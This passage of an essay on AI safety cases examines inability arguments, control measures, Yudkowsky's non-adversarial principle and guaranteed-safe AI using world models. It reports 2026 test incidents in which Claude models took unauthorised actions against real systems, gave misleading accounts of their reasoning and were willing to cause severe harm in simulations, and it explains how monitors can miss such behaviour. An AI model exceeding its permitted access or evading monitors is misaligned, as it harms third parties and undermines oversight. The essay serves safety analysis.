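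A measured bound can still support a decision if it is treated as valid only for a set period. Google, for example, sets alert thresholds and assumes that if a model stays below one, its successors will not reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that the safety case specify which observations would invalidate it.

The better reply is to rely less on inability. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early safety cases to use inability arguments and later ones to need something else, because models would eventually cross the dangerous thresholds. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts DeepMind's argument by adding control measures. Many objections that would defeat the inability argument alone weaken this version less, and according to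 the paper there is a strong case for removing the inability branch.

Control arguments need tests too, because the developer has to show that the system can't get around the restrictions. But some of the numbers in these arguments come from equipment, such as the physical limit on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose. Control also requires the developer to protect the model's weights from theft.

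### When the access limit is not there

A control argument fails if its restrictions are not actually enforced. On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth in August. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in tests built by an outside partner had left the models connected.

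The testers made a false assumption about the interface, that a model could reach only the machines in the exercise. As is standard in such tests, they had also switched off the safeguards that normally stop Claude from helping with cyberattacks, so isolation was the main protection left. As with the Bluetooth proof, the description was clear, but the system people ran did not match it.

The fourth incident happened in January, and nobody noticed it for months. The Anthropic assessment explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs out of 141,006. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing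 any of the six.

A separate incident shows that an access limit does not rule out unauthorised actions within the access a model is given. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK government's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in one of its tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In Hurwicz's terms, the forbidden moves were part of the true game from the start, and the testers relied on the model to play the legal game.

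These failures are a reason to check access limits, but they don't show that such limits are worthless. A program inside the test environment can try to contact an outside server before each run and cancel the run if it gets an answer. No comparably simple check exists for a claim about a model's intentions.

Developers can also add further layers of protection, but these help much less if they don't fail independently. If isolation fails in one run in 1,000 and a monitor independently misses one bad action in 100, both should fail together in only one run in 100,000. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the three July incidents, the newest ones, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the case that worried the company most, because they would have classified the surroundings as simulated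 based on that reasoning. The testers wrongly believed the model was isolated, so their prompt told it that it was in a simulation, and the model repeated this in its reasoning. When the same error weakens both layers, the combined failure rate could be close to one in 1,000.

### What counts as a break, and what a bound costs

In the chosen-plaintext game, the referee knows whether the messages came from the left or the right, so the winner is always clear, but alignment has no such referee. DeepMind argues for the absence of "severe harm" without defining the term. In other work, the company describes severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and leaves society to decide which incidents qualify.

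Barrett and colleagues could not review a promise without a threshold, so they set one at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Their Knight Capital example falls below this threshold because the firm lost about $460 million, while the CrowdStrike outage is well above it. So people can disagree about whether a counterexample counts even after someone has set a threshold. Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the promise covered honest mistakes, or whether it covered a misaligned model working with a malicious user.

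A developer can avoid much of this by defining narrower breaks, such as a copy of the weights leaving the building, a program contacting an address that is not on a list, or an agent changing a file outside its own folder. The developer can then determine from a log whether any of these happened. But narrow breaks leave out any harm that a system does through its permitted output. An agent that changes no files outside its folder can still produce a false research result that people act on. A guarantee against narrow breaks is therefore about containment, and calling it an alignment guarantee would overstate it.

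The other objection is that bounding a system's capabilities makes it less useful. In encryption, the attacker and the user are different people, so limiting one need not hinder the other, but an AI system is both the potential attacker and the product. Barrett and colleagues point out that situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a model a better product, so the developer is working to build abilities that the safety case requires the model to lack. Clymer and colleagues give inability arguments their lowest rating for scalability because a system that could do half of all cognitive work in a major economy, weighted by economic value, could probably also support itself and spread on the internet.

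How much a bound reduces a system's usefulness depends on what the bound limits. A system that searches for mathematical proofs can be extremely capable without network access, but a system that books travel needs it. Requiring human review reduces usefulness more. If an agent makes 10,000 changes a day and its reviewers can check 200, the company must either leave 98 percent of the changes unchecked or limit the agent to 200 a day.

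Clymer and colleagues think control could work for much more capable systems than inability could, perhaps even for some whose output people can no longer evaluate reliably. They say it might fail for those systems because monitoring gets harder when nobody can easily judge the work, and because a system that produces superhuman research might also produce escape plans that no red team has considered. Even such a system might be unable to spend enough of its computing power on escape plans to outdo the red team. This argument depends on a bound on the system's capabilities, and Clymer and colleagues are unsure how far the argument goes.

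### A system that isn't looking for a way out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, rejects relying on limits. His *non-adversarial principle*, set out on the website Arbital, is that an AI system should be designed so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If an AI is not ready to use the internet, its makers should first ask how to build one that would do no harm with a connection. They may still leave it disconnected, but only as a backup. He compares this to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though their plan never calls for the core to melt.

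Yudkowsky also proposed an *omnipotence test*, which a system passes if it would still be safe after suddenly gaining unlimited knowledge and power. A guarantee that depends on t and q fails this test by construction. In his view, developers should not build a program that searches for ways to defeat them, even if the search finds nothing.

The incidents of 2026 fit his example closely, since the testers thought the cable was unplugged. The Anthropic assessment similarly concludes that Claude should behave well when other layers of protection fail. One model stopped when it identified its surroundings as real, but it usually carried on when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript. In such reruns, Mythos 5 stopped only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

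The principle is hard to fault as an aim for training, but as a guarantee it requires evidence about a model's motives, and that evidence is weak. In a simulated copy of one of the tests, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models behaved in similar ways about 30 percent of the time, but only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Since they were right, the result is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

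A model's account of its reasons isn't reliable evidence either. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they mistook the targets for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task.

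Anyone making a trustworthiness argument also has to show that good behaviour will last. Clymer and colleagues warn of models that behave well until they detect a real chance of misbehaving successfully, and of rare inputs that appear in use but not in tests. Hurwicz's theory has a similar difficulty because it includes no way to recognise an intervenor, someone who keeps the rules out of conviction.

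Yudkowsky's principle conflicts less with capability bounds than it seems to. A cryptographer doesn't create the worst possible attacker by assuming one, and a developer can likewise train a model to be well-meaning and then work out what would happen if the training had failed. The principle does conflict with safety methods that reward a model for beating its overseers. In DeepMind's debate experiment, for instance, the critics learned to invent quotations because they were rewarded for winning. The principle is therefore a good reason for developers to be careful about what they reward in training, but not a reason to avoid stating a guarantee for the worst case.

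### Proofs about a model of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed another way to state a guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A *guaranteed safe* AI system comes with a quantitative assurance made from three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave
- a *safety specification*, the property that the system must satisfy
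- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification in the world model

For a system π, a world model W and a small number ε, one such assurance is

Pr[the specification holds when π acts in W] ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose an AI system controls the pump in a tank that holds 100 litres. The world model allows water to flow in at up to 3 litres a minute, in any pattern. The pump removes 5 litres a minute but takes 2 minutes to start. The specification is that the tank never overflows. If the system always starts the pump when the level reaches 90 litres, the level can rise to at most 90 + 2 × 3 = 96 litres before the pump begins to lower it. The specification therefore holds in W with certainty, and ε is 0.

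The proof covers every pattern of inflow within the limit, including one that an enemy chose. The limit of 3 litres a minute plays the same role as t and q in the encryption games. If a pipe bursts and lets in 6 litres a minute, the level reaches 90 + 2 × 6 = 102 litres and the tank overflows. The proof remains correct, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes an inflow of at most 3 litres a minute.

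This approach avoids some of the trouble with inability arguments. The verifier examines the rule that the system follows, so nobody has to measure how capable the system is, provided it can affect the tank only through the pump. The specification also defines in advance what counts as a break. The difficulty moves to the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the range of possible outcomes. It need not describe everything else.

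Critics doubt that anyone can meet this requirement outside simple settings. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve processes too complicated to model in enough detail. The 2026 incidents are an example of the first problem, because a world model of those tests would have left out the internet, and a verifier could have certified them as safe.

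An accurate world model can still be unsafe. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, traces how errors in observation, memory, prediction, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions and then persist when the model updates. Planning can make a small error much worse. Suppose a world model classifies a million possible plans with 99.99 percent accuracy, and its only errors are 100 dangerous plans that it labels safe. If those plans appear fastest because they take forbidden shortcuts, a planner that looks for the fastest plan will choose one of them.

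Work since 2024 has tried to make learned world models easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent should learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agent should also detect events that the model doesn't allow. In the tank example, operators would know that the guarantee no longer applied if a flow meter showed more than 3 litres a minute. The paper is a research plan, but it cites results on parts of the problem, including learned models with measurable error and methods that improve an agent's behaviour while guaranteeing safety.

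Of the three components, the verifier has probably gained the most from recent progress, because AI models can now write and check long formal proofs, as Claude did for the main 3SUM results. But faster proofs don't make a world model more accurate or reveal what a specification omits. For now, the approach is much better suited to a pump whose surroundings engineers can describe and measure than to an agent that reads web pages and writes to strangers.
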